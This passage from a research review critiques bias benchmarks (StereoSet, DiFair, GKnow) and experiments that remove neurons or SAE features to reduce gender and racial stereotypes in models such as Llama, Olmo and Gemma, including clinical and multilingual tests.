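A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 would score 90 × 40/50 = 72. The lms would drop if an edit made the model produce nonsense. But it doesn't test factual gender, so a model could lose the knowledge that a waitress is a woman and still get a perfect score. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* relied on StereoSet to judge its neuron removals, so it couldn't have detected this loss.

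Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, point out another weakness of ss. A model gets the ideal score of 50 if it strongly prefers the stereotype on half the items and the opposite on the other half, even though it is not neutral.

Zakizadeh and colleagues' own test, DiFair, has 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with a gendered word removed. In 984 of them, another word determines the missing word's gender, so a model should favour one gender. The other 1,522 contain no such clue, so the model should favour neither. For each sentence, they measure the gap between the probabilities of the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word. The gender-specific score is the average gap on the sentences with a clue. The gender-neutral score is one minus the average gap on the sentences without one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these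 two scores.

Several older debiasing methods gained neutrality by losing knowledge. The table shows some of the results for BERT-base, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Further training on text with genders swapped | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |

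Auto-Debias ranks first on neutrality alone but last on the overall score. Models can also look neutral because they are less capable. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, had a gender-neutral score of 93.6 without any debiasing, but a gender-specific score of only 30.1. It was also worse at filling in blanks generally.

DiFair uses the absolute difference between the male and female probabilities, so its gender-specific score measures how confidently a model picks a gender, not whether it picks the right one. A model that confidently predicted that every waitress was a man would score well.

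### Removing gender neurons from Llama and Olmo

Veloso and Schütze's GKnow test does specify the right answer. Each prompt gives one sign of gender, and the model has to supply another. The expected answer after "The sister is nice, isn't" is "she", based on factual gender, while "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't" is based on a stereotype. In other prompts, the model has to name a gender directly, or the прompt uses names and stereotyped adjectives such as "nurturing". The experiments used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts.

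Veloso and Schütze first looked for circuits in two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that can do a task almost on its own. To find one, they paired each prompt with a version about the opposite gender. For each connection, they estimated how much the answer would change if the connection carried its value from the other version. They then kept enough of the most important connections for the circuit to recover at least 80% of the model's performance.

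In Llama, the circuit found on stereotyped prompts also did very well on factual ones, which is evidence against stereotypes having separate machinery. On prompts where the answer is a gender, the stereotype circuit recovered 100% of performance when the clue was a pronoun, 93% when it was a name and 83% when it was a noun such as "sister". Each figure was slightly higher than that of the circuit found on that type of prompt.

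Transfer was weaker in the other direction. Circuits for the three types of factual prompt recovered 42%, 49% and 71% of performance on stereotyped prompts, compared with 80% for the stereotype circuit. The stereotyped task may therefore need an extra step, such as linking nurses with women, before shared components turn "female" into an answer. Editing that step could in principle remove the stereotype without removing factual knowledge of gender.

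Veloso and Schütze then used integrated gradients to find the neurons with the largest effect on stereotyped prompts, and set the top 10 or 50 in the whole model to zero. In the table, "chosen" is the percentage of prompts where the model preferred that answer, and "gap" is the average difference between the probabilities of a masculine and a feminine answer, in percentage points.

| Measure | Llama: none removed | 10 | 50 | Olmo: none removed | 10 | 50 |
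|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow: stereotyped answer chosen | 78.8 | 77.5 | 52.5 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 66.3 |
| GKnow: factual answer chosen | 100 | 98.9 | 89.6 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| GKnow: gap on stereotyped prompts | 21.8 | 16.7 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| GKnow: gap on factual prompts | 43.8 | 38.5 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 23.4 |
| DiFair: gap without a gender clue | 6.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
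| DiFair: gap with a gender clue | 45.6 | 40.3 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| StereoSet: stereotype chosen | 65.4 | 65.4 | 60.6 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 62.5 |

Removing 50 neurons from Llama shrank the DiFair gap by 66% both with and without a gender clue. By this measure, the edit made the model less confident about gender everywhere and did not single out bias. Under DiFair's formula, the overall score would fall from about 61 to 26 for Llama and from 63 to 42 for Olmo.

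On StereoSet, the same edits look mildly helpful. Both models chose the stereotype about five points less often, and chose the anti-stereotype a little more often. Someone who ran only this test would see a small success and no sign that Llama now got a tenth of the factual prompts wrong. (The changes in StereoSet probabilities for Llama weren't statistically significant, and the experiment used only 104 of its items, so the apparent success is itself weak.)

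Some of the change on stereotyped prompts may be good, since Llama with 50 neurons removed preferred a neutral answer such as "they" or "person" on 30% of them, up from none. But the damage went beyond gender when Veloso and Schütze removed just five neurons from Olmo. Among its ten most likely next words on prompts that call for a pronoun, personal pronouns fell from 308 occurrences to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

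As a control, removing random neurons had no measurable effect. A second control removed neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped prompts but not for factual ones, and this had almost no effect. With 50 of these removed, Llama's final choices didn't change, and the probability of the stereotyped answer rose by 0.3 points. The neurons that noticeably affected stereotypes were the ones that also handled factual gender.

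### Why the studies disagree

SAE features may be better targets than neurons, as they were for Marks and colleagues' profession classifier. An SAE might separate "nurses are women" from "waitresses are women" where no single neuron does. But Shan and Mueller tested only features, and Veloso and Schütze tested only neurons, on different models and prompts, so their results can't show whether features are better.

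The method of removing neurons also matters. When Veloso and Schütze set 50 neurons in Llama to their average values instead of zero, stereotyped choices fell by 10 points and factual ones by only 1.1, which looks fairly selective. In Olmo, the same change reduced factual choices by 26 points and stereotyped ones by 16. Zero is a normal value for an SAE feature, which is usually off, but it may be an unusual one for a neuron, so zeroing neurons could have caused some of the damage in the main experiment.

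The knowledge tests also differ. Shan and Mueller's control uses only names, and knowledge of names seems to be one of the easier kinds to protect. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from nouns such as "sister" had an 84% overlap with the stereotype circuit, compared with 48% for the circuit that infers gender from names. (Overlap is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number of components in either.) An edit could therefore preserve the model's knowledge of names and still damage its understanding of "sister" or "waitress". These words have no obvious equivalent for race, which GKnow doesn't cover.

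The most important difference between the studies is probably how they measure knowledge. Shan and Mueller count right answers, while Veloso and Schütze also measure probabilities. A model can become much less confident in an answer and still get it right. Suppose a model favours "Asian" over its default label by 10 points for the name Ming and by 2 points for engineers, and then an edit subtracts 3 points from both margins. The model still labels Ming "Asian", but it now gives engineers the default label. The edit looks precise if we only count right answers, even though it reduced both margins by the same amount.

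Removing 10 neurons from Olmo reduced stereotyped choices by 16% in relative terms and factual choices by less than 2%. This resembles Shan and Mueller's race result and would count as a success by their standard. But the gap on factual prompts fell by 24%, so the model had become noticeably less confident in the factual answers.

Counting answers is reasonable because users see the answers, not the probabilities. An edit that removes weak stereotypes but keeps strong knowledge could be useful even if both rely on the same components. It would also be fragile, because the knowledge would be weakened too, and a harder question or a stronger edit could make the model answer incorrectly.

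A better test would remove SAE features and neurons from the same model and compare how each removal affects GKnow's factual and stereotyped prompts, with random features as a control. It would also match the two sets of prompts by the model's confidence before the edit. If an edit then reduced the model's confidence on the stereotyped prompts but not on the matched factual ones, that would be good evidence that stereotypes can be separated from factual knowledge.

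## Race features in clinical language models

A clinical model needs some knowledge about demographic groups. For example, uterine fibroids and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy) are more common among Black women in the United States. But the model shouldn't rate a patient as more likely to use cocaine because he is Black. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025; ICLR 2026) tests whether SAE features can expose and remove this kind of bias. The features exposed some disturbing associations. Using the features to remove bias worked fairly well when the model generated fictional patients, but hardly at all when it processed notes about real ones.

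The experiments used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with an existing SAE of about 16,000 features for a middle layer of each model (layer 12 in the 2B model and layer 20 in the 9B model).

### Finding a feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace took discharge summaries, which recount a patient's hospital stay, from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records. They used one summary per adult patient and included only patients who had reported their race as white or Black. For each summary, they recorded each feature's highest value, then trained a linear probe to predict race from these values. A penalty on the probe's weights, like the one in CircuitLasso, made it rely on few features. The SAE had learned its features without labels, but finding one that predicted race required race labels.

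In both models, the feature with the largest weight responds to the term "African-American". Ahsan and Wallace call it the "Black latent". To see how well it predicts race on its own, they computed its AUROC, which is the probability that the feature has a higher value on a random Black patient's summary than on a random white patient's, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The feature scored 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model, so it predicts race better than guessing but is often wrong.

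Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, which suggests that the feature picks up other clues. The passages that activate it are better evidence of this than its AUROC of 0.63, which explicit mentions alone could produce if few enough of the patients were Black. If the feature fired only on explicit mentions, and a share p of Black patients' summaries contained one, its AUROC would be 0.5 + p/2, so a score of 0.63 would require p to be 26%. If half the patients were Black, p could be at most 8.6%, but if only a tenth were, it could be as high as 43%.

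### New labels for medical text

Before reading those passages, Ahsan and Wallace had to deal with the features' existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features. These descriptions are based on general text, and many made little sense for hospital notes. One feature was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it fired on heart valve replacements. Another was described as being about highway improvements but responded to blood flow and dialysis, probably because "bypass" is used in both road building and surgery.

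They therefore had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write new descriptions. For each feature, they gave the model the ten clinical passages that activated the feature most strongly and ten that didn't. They then scored each description on how well it distinguished new passages that activate the feature from ones that don't.

Relabelling matters for bias because a researcher who searches for race features by description will miss any that are mislabelled. But a description based on one hospital's notes can be too narrow. Llama described one feature in the 9B model as responding to patients who are Russian or speak Russian, but a manual check showed that it responds to ethnicity in general. The hospital's patients may explain the mistake, since Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Russian was the most frequent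 language among the white patients in a set of MIMIC-III sentences that mention language or country of origin.

Having doctors write the labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, because doctors can disagree. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Margetis, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "chest pain", "troponin" and "ST segment", which one doctor might label "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". It recommends recording such disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote.

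### Cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds

In the discharge summaries, the feature for Black identity fired strongly on "Black" and "African-American", as expected. It also fired on conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and gestational hypertension. More worryingly, it fired on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the pattern isn't limited to Gemma.

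Biased clinical notes may not fully explain such associations. Gemma learned mostly from general text, and even a model trained on hospital notes may not reflect them accurately. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) used 98 sentence templates from real notes to test a model trained on MIMIC-III. Of the statistically significant links between demographic groups and descriptions of patients, 65.6% contradicted the patterns in the notes, as did 80% of the links for Black patients.

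The SAE could also cause part of the association. Chanin and colleagues showed that a small dictionary tends to mix correlated features, and this one, with 16,000 features, is small. Gemma might represent race and incarceration separately, with the SAE combining them into one feature because they often occur together in its training text. A list of activating passages would look the same whether Gemma or the SAE had combined them.

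### Making patients "more Black"

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affects Gemma's output by increasing the feature's activation while the model processed short accounts of 500 hospital stays. The prompt asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. It instructed the model to state the patient's race, answer "Yes" or "No", and then give its reasoning.

The edit adds a multiple of the strongest feature's value to the chosen feature r:

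f′ᵣ = fᵣ + α × max(f₁, f₂, …)

The SAE then rebuilds the activation from the edited values. The table shows the change in the share of patients judged at risk and how often the output named the race the researchers were steering towards.

| Model | Feature | Change in share judged at risk | Output names that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +0.51 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −0.01 | 80% |
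| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +0.80 | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +0.09 | 100% |

Steering towards race changed many of the answers. In one example, the 2B model at first wrote that the note didn't mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After steering, it wrote that the patient was African American and at risk, and gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons. Ahsan and Wallace searched all the steered explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none that cited race as a factor. Models that screen job applicants can also leave race out of their explanations. However, the prompt asked for the reasoning after the answer, so these explanations justify a decision already made. The test doesn't show whether a model that reasons first would mention race.

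The 0.51 and 0.80 are hard to interpret, partly because the model had to begin its answer with the patient's race. It had usually already written "African American" by the time it wrote "Yes" or "No". Steering might have changed the risk assessment directly, or it might only have made the model write those words, which then changed the assessment. Either would be a racial bias, but they call for different remedies. Researchers could distinguish them by leaving out the question about race, or by keeping the written race fixed while steering.

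The results also depend on how Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength α. On 100 separate notes, they divided the share of "Yes" answers by the perplexity of the text and looked for a strength that made this ratio high. Dividing by perplexity guards against strengths that produce gibberish, but the rule still favours strengths that make the model answer "Yes". The results therefore show roughly how far the feature can shift the model's answers while its text remains readable, not how much more dangerous Gemma rates an ordinary Black patient.

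Steering with the white feature at a strength chosen in the same way had little effect, but the feature isn't a well-matched control. Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a feature in the middle layers that responded only to white people, because the candidates also responded to phrases like "white blood cell". They instead used features from layers 19 and 31, about three quarters of the way through each model. Arad and colleagues found that late features tend to affect the next word directly, so these may have made the model write "white" without much influence on how it assessed the patient. The strengths also differed in the 9B model, at 0.06 for the Black feature and 0.9 for the white one, although strengths aren't really comparable between layers.

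If the SAE mixed race with incarceration and violence, adding the feature would make a patient seem both more Black and more likely to have been in prison, and the link to prison alone might raise the predicted risk of belligerence. A simpler test would be to write "African-American" or "white" into the notes and compare the answers. Ahsan and Wallace did this for other questions, and the differences were much smaller.

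### Invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace first tried to reduce bias in vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary patients used for teaching. The prompt named a condition and asked for a vignette with full demographics, including race. They chose three conditions that strongly activate the Black feature and generated 500 vignettes for each. They then repeated this with the feature set to zero, and separately with an added instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

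| Model | Condition | Black patients with no edit | With the prompt | With ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |
| 2B | Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| 2B | History of cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |

Ablation reduced the share by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 18 for the prompt. The paper gives about 30% for ablation, which is lower than its table implies. This is one of the few cases where an SAE edit clearly beat prompting. Even so, almost half the imaginary cocaine users were still Black, though only about one in seven Americans is Black.

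The task also favours ablation. The experiment counts how often the race in the model's output is Black. A feature that promotes the words "Black" and "African-American" directly affects this count, so removing it could lower the count without changing the model's associations with cocaine. The feature was also known to be active for the three conditions. Ahsan and Wallace call the task somewhat contrived and its result weak evidence of practical value.

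### Real patient notes

In the harder tests, race was instead part of the input, and the model had to answer a medical question with "Yes" or "No".

In three of the tests, the model was given an account of a hospital stay and predicted whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each account, identical except that one described the patient as African-American and the other as white. They removed accounts that revealed the answer, such as those containing the phrase "cocaine abuse". The fourth test used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases by Logé and colleagues (2021) in which every patient should receive pain medication. In these cases, the patient's name changed along with the stated race.

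Most of these edits wouldn't change the final answer, so Ahsan and Wallace measured the logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For each version of a case they calculated

L = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

and defined the racial gap as

Δ = L(Black version) − L(white version)

L is the log odds of "Yes" over "No", so a gap of 0.15 means that describing the patient as Black multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about e^0.15 = 1.16.

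Every gap was statistically significant before any edit, but most were modest. The largest, 0.51 for fibroids, raised the odds by 67%. On the pain cases, the 2B model was slightly more likely to give medication to Black patients, while the 9B model was slightly less likely to.

### Ablation barely changes the gap

Ahsan and Wallace also looked beyond the single Black feature. Using the new clinical descriptions, they selected every feature related to race or ethnicity and checked the list by hand, which left seven features in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. They set all of these to zero. For comparison, they told the model in the prompt not to make assumptions based on the patient's race.

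| Task | Model | Cases | Gap before | Gap after ablation | Effect of prompt on gap | FLDD of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | 0.15 | no change | overcorrected | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 229 | 0.18 | about 0.15 | reduced | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 100 | 0.17 | no change | reduced | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | 0.51 | about 0.46 | reduced | 2.9% |
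| Pain medication | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | no change | reduced | 0.3% |

The prompt reduced the gap in four of the five tests. On cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model noticeably more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients. Ablation had no effect in three tests and a slight effect in the other two.

The last column gives another measure from the paper, the fractional logit difference decrease:

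FLDD = 1 − L(after ablation) / L(before ablation)

FLDD measures how much ablation changed the model's overall preference for "Yes" or "No", not the share of the bias it removed. If L is 4.2 for the Black version of a case and 4.0 for the white version, an edit that lowers only the first number to 4.0 removes the whole gap, but its average FLDD is 2.4%. An edit that lowers both numbers by 2 has an average FLDD of about 49% and leaves the gap at 0.2.

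A small FLDD is therefore desirable in a precise edit meant to remove only bias. In these tests, ablation failed because it hardly changed the gap, and the small FLDD only confirms that the edit had very little effect of any kind. The estimated effects of the features are also small, with a change in L of at most about 0.07 from setting any one of the race features to zero.

Ablating race features in five consecutive layers gave almost the same FLDD values as ablating them in one layer, between 0.03% and 3.0%. Editing only one layer therefore doesn't seem to be why the ablation failed. However, by the middle of the network, the model may already have copied information about race from the word "African-American" to other tokens.

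In this experiment, deleting the stated race would have been an even simpler remedy than a prompt. The two versions of each hospital account differed only in those words, so the gap would have been exactly zero. As with the nurses and professors, the test can't show whether an SAE would help with the less obvious signs of race that remain in a note without the label.

Those less obvious signs could matter a great deal. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that nine leading language models recommended less thorough care when a note about an invented patient contained stigmatising language. A note can contain such language even if it doesn't mention the patient's race.

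### When should race matter?

Ahsan and Wallace wanted only to stop a model from using race where it is irrelevant to the task. They didn't aim for demographic parity, which would require the models to answer "Yes" equally often for Black and white patients. Demographic parity can do harm in medicine, because a model might have to ignore real clinical differences associated with race to achieve it.

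They argue that race is irrelevant in the hospital accounts because the model should look for evidence in one patient's history, not apply population averages. This is reasonable for cocaine abuse but less clearly so for fibroids and gestational hypertension, because they asked the model whether the patient was "at risk" based on the note, which stated the patient's race. A doctor who answered that a Black woman had a somewhat higher risk of fibroids would be right. Some of the largest gap in the experiment may therefore reflect medical knowledge, and removing it wouldn't obviously be an improvement. The pain cases avoid this problem because every patient should get the medication.

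### Why did removing race features fail?

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model represents race fairly compactly when it writes a vignette, so a single feature has a large effect. When it reads a long clinical note, race may be spread over many features and entangled with clinical concepts. Removing race would then require removing some of those concepts too, which could make the model worse at medicine. Ahsan and Wallace also point out that the SAE would be much less useful as an explanation, because someone would have to work out whether each active clinical feature actually represented race.

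In an earlier study, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) also found that information about a patient's race was more dispersed through a model than information about gender, which was concentrated in the middle layers.

Hu and colleagues studied how three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent race in sentences from MIMIC-III. Some of the sentences state the patient's race explicitly, and others hint at it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter. Probes trained on the explicit sentences pointed to words like "African" and "Asian", while those trained on the hints pointed to countries such as Haiti, Russia and Vietnam. A model therefore seems to have several representations of race, and an edit aimed at explicit labels could miss the others.

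They then asked the models to infer a patient's race from the hints. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of neurons associated with explicit mentions of the wrong race corrected about 80% of Llama's mistakes. Neurons associated with the hints worked less well and left some of the original errors in place. But Hu and colleagues tried these edits only on sentences the models had got wrong. Suppressing "Asian" will correct white patients labelled Asian, but it might also make the model mislabel Asian patients. Like the vignettes, the test covered naming a race and not making medical decisions.

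The problem could also lie in the SAE. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied mortgage decisions by Gemma 3 12B, using applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Tripathy and Buckmann searched SAEs at four layers for features whose activity differed between the two groups, controlling for income, credit score and other financial details. The features they found had no apparent connection with race. Yet steering with a difference-in-means direction for race could, at high strength, turn nearly all approvals of white applicants into denials. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that an SAE with 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. Ahsan and Wallace used SAEs of the same size, so a larger one might have worked better on the patient notes too.

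### Pain decisions in newer models

The pain cases may have contained too little bias for any edit to remove. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in November 2026, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 12B. They varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name, and gave 14 of the models the Q-Pain cases. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was significant after correcting for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, all but one of the differences in rated pain were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

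The results were less certain for decisions to give opioids. An initial study of four models on six cases couldn't rule out racial differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race, since the white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

This result is consistent with Ahsan and Wallace's findings because they measured logits. A logit gap of 0.2 raises a 50% chance of "Yes" to 55%, and a 95% chance to only 96%, so a test that counts answers would usually miss it. The result also suggests that the gaps they found in Q-Pain would seldom change a patient's treatment.

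### Prompts can break correct answers

Prompting did better than ablation on the patient notes, but Ahsan and Wallace judged it only by the racial gap. A prompt can narrow that gap while making a model's diagnoses worse.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases, and changed one word giving the patient's gender. The change altered between 9.7% and 53.5% of the diagnoses, depending on the disease, even though the medical evidence stayed the same.

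They then tried two prompts, one telling the model to be objective and the other telling it to rely only on clinical findings. The "objective" prompt corrected 20.5% of the wrong answers but turned 3.6% of the right ones wrong. Because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than six to one, it introduced 83 more errors than it fixed. The "clinical findings" prompt introduced 126 more than it fixed. Asking the model to reason step by step turned 47.5% of the right answers wrong.

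Sakib and colleagues' own method, which doesn't look for a gender direction, compares the answer the model favours at an early layer with the one it favours at the last layer. It uses the pattern to decide whether to strengthen that preference, oppose it or leave the answer alone. This corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. It also reduced the share of hypertension diagnoses that changed with the patient's gender from 53.5% to 38.0%. Sakib and colleagues tested gender but not race, so we don't yet know whether the prompts that narrowed the racial gaps that Ahsan and Wallace found also reduce accuracy.

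### A warning light for doctors

Even if ablation doesn't work, a doctor might be able to use the features to tell when a model is using race. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan says a race feature would "light up" when race informs the output. The doctor could then discount the recommendation, or the developers could retrain the model. Ahsan adds that asking a model to be unbiased helps but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will be.

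The results so far don't support using the features this way. The Black feature activates on mentions of cocaine and gunshot wounds, so it would often activate for white patients, and an AUROC of 0.63 or 0.72 would mean many false alarms. It can also be active without much influence on the answer, as it was in the patient notes. Margetis recommends using SAE features to audit models and form hypotheses, because they can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. The associations with prison and violence were useful in this way because they gave Ahsan and Wallace a specific bias to test for.

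## Stereotype features across languages

Researchers have tested most edits of demographic features only in English. A multilingual model might store a stereotype once and use it in every language, in which case an edit found with English text should reduce bias in all of them. Or it might learn the stereotype separately in each language, and researchers would then have to repeat the work for each one.

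Models share some features across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), most grammatical concepts had several SAE features that were influential in nearly all languages. But stereotypes vary between cultures, so their features may not be shared in the same way.

### Reading gender and erasing it

*Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) reports that a linear classifier trained to read gender in English, French or Spanish also worked well in the other two languages. Erasing gender in one language transferred less well to the others. This can happen when languages share only some of the directions that encode gender. Suppose English encodes gender along directions g and e, and French along g and f. A classifier that uses g works in both languages, but removing g and e from French leaves f, which still encodes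 gender.

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, had a similar problem with SentDebias, which extends Bolukbasi's PCA method from words to sentences. They used English text to find bias directions in the last layer of the multilingual model Aya Expanse 8B, then projected them out. They also tried this in a space shared across languages. To build it, they trained a small autoencoder on translated TED talks to compress each sentence to 128 numbers, with similar numbers for a sentence and its translation.

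The table shows how far the share of stereotyped choices was from the ideal 50%, in percentage points, averaged over gender, race and religion.

| Test language | No edit | Edit in the model's own space | Edit in the shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

In the model's own space, the English directions barely helped in the other languages. They worked much better in the shared space, although each sample had only 40 sentence pairs. Compressing the activations may also have caused some of the improvement. Running them through the autoencoder without debiasing could test this.

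### Two multilingual tests

Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested whether the effects of individual SAE features transfer between languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used one benchmark, MBBQ, to select features and another, SHADES, to measure the effect of removing them. This makes it less likely that a feature seems effective only because it suits the format of one test.

*MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) translates part of the BBQ bias test from English into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. With help from native speakers, it keeps only stereotypes found in all four languages, which leaves 98 of the 325 templates. It excludes race, religion and nationality because those stereotypes differ too much between cultures, so features selected on MBBQ can't show whether race features transfer between languages.

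Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025), in *SHADES*, collected 304 stereotypes and translated them into 16 languages, including English, Spanish and Dutch but not Turkish. They paired stereotypes with contrasting sentences, such as "Boys like blue" with "Girls like blue". The bias score is

(1/|S|) log P(S|B) − (1/|C|) log P(C|B)

where B is the beginning that the two sentences share, S and C are the tokens that differ, and |S| and |C| are the numbers of those tokens. A positive score means that the model prefers the stereotype.

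This kind of score can give the wrong direction for an association. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B associated "good at math" with girls more than boys, by 0.33, but also associated "bad at math" with girls more, by 0.48. Subtracting the second number from the first leaves a slight association, of 0.15, between boys and being good at math. Between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes they tested had contradictory results like this. A feature that made all statements about girls more likely could therefore affect the SHADES score without having anything to do with a stereotype.

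### Choosing features by the answer

Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared each feature's strength on the stereotyped answer and on the alternative, such as "grandfather" and "grandson" in the story about booking a cab by phone. They used only stories that don't give the answer, and kept the three features with the largest differences for each social category, layer and type of activation.

MBBQ's opposite questions could help screen out features that respond only to a group, such as old people, since the stereotyped answer to who was comfortable with the phone is "grandson". But the selected features still seem to include many of these group features.

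Of the 139 selected Llama features with published descriptions, 123 matched the category they were selected on. They include features for pronouns, family members, later life, body weight and LGBTQ identities. These descriptions are evidence that the method finds features about the right topic, but not that the features carry stereotypes. The descriptions cover only 8% of the 1,741 features selected from that set of SAEs.

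### Removing one feature at a time

The researchers set each feature to zero and measured the change in the SHADES score. They used four sets of SAEs, two trained on English and two on several languages. In the table, "significant reductions" is the share of all combinations of a feature and a type of bias that showed a significant reduction.

| SAE set | Training text | Features active at once | Features tested | Average change in bias | Significant reductions |
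|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | English | 50 | 535 | −0.0553 | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope | English | about 158 | 744 | −0.0156 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | Multilingual | about 26,893 | 702 | −0.0008 | 4.3% |
| Llama-Multi | Multilingual | about 10,827 | 499 | +0.0002 | 1.8% |

Removing a feature could raise or lower bias. For disability, ablation raised bias by 0.280 on average with Llama-Scope but lowered it by 0.090 with Gemma-Scope. If the significance tests were two-sided at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce significant reductions in about 2.5% of cases. Only Llama-Scope had significant reductions far more often than this.

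In the two English-trained sets, 18–20% of the combinations had a medium or large effect (a Cohen's d of at least 0.5 in either direction). Cohen's d divides the average change by its standard deviation, so a small but consistent change can count as large. Qwen-Multi had the highest share of large effects, 11.7%, even though its biggest reduction in bias was only 0.123.

The edit also replaced the whole activation with the SAE's imperfect copy. If the baseline was the original model, the measured changes include the effects of the copy's errors. These errors could matter a lot, because a feature for autism, for example, should be off in most SHADES sentences, so setting it to zero there should change nothing. SAEs with fewer active features usually make less accurate copies, which might explain why Llama-Scope had the largest average effect. Another explanation is that one feature out of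 50 carries more information than one out of thousands.

The multilingual SAEs are hardly sparse, with about a third of the features active at once in Llama-Multi and 82% in Qwen-Multi. Their weak results therefore don't refute *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which introduced the Llama-Multi SAEs and argues that SAEs trained only on English make steering unreliable in other languages.

### Which effects hold across languages?

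Tumurchuluun and colleagues call a feature language-agnostic if

(standard deviation of its effects across languages) / (average size of its effects) < 0.5

For example, a feature that changes bias by −0.10, −0.08 and −0.06 in the three languages has a ratio of 0.2 and passes. One with changes of −0.10, −0.02 and +0.03 has a ratio of about 1.1 and fails. The same criterion determines whether a feature holds across social categories, with categories in place of languages.

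By this standard, 18% of the Llama-Scope features were language-agnostic, compared with 6–7% in the other three sets. No feature in any set had effects that held across categories. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that stable effects are more common across languages than across categories, though still rare.

However, the criterion is much easier to meet with three languages than with six or more categories. If a feature's effects were independent random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, it would pass 7–11% of the time with three languages, depending on how one calculates the standard deviation, and less than 1% of the time with six categories. The results for three of the four sets are therefore no better than chance. Llama-Scope did better, but errors in the SAE's copy could also push bias in the same direction in all three languages.

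There is little reason yet to think that language-agnostic features are better targets for reducing bias. In Llama-Scope, removing them reduced bias by 46–79%, depending on the language, compared with 32–55% for the other features. But the two multilingual sets showed no such advantage, and in Gemma-Scope, removing the other features reduced bias more for English and Spanish. The criterion for classifying a feature as language-agnostic also favours features with large effects, because it divides by the average effect size.

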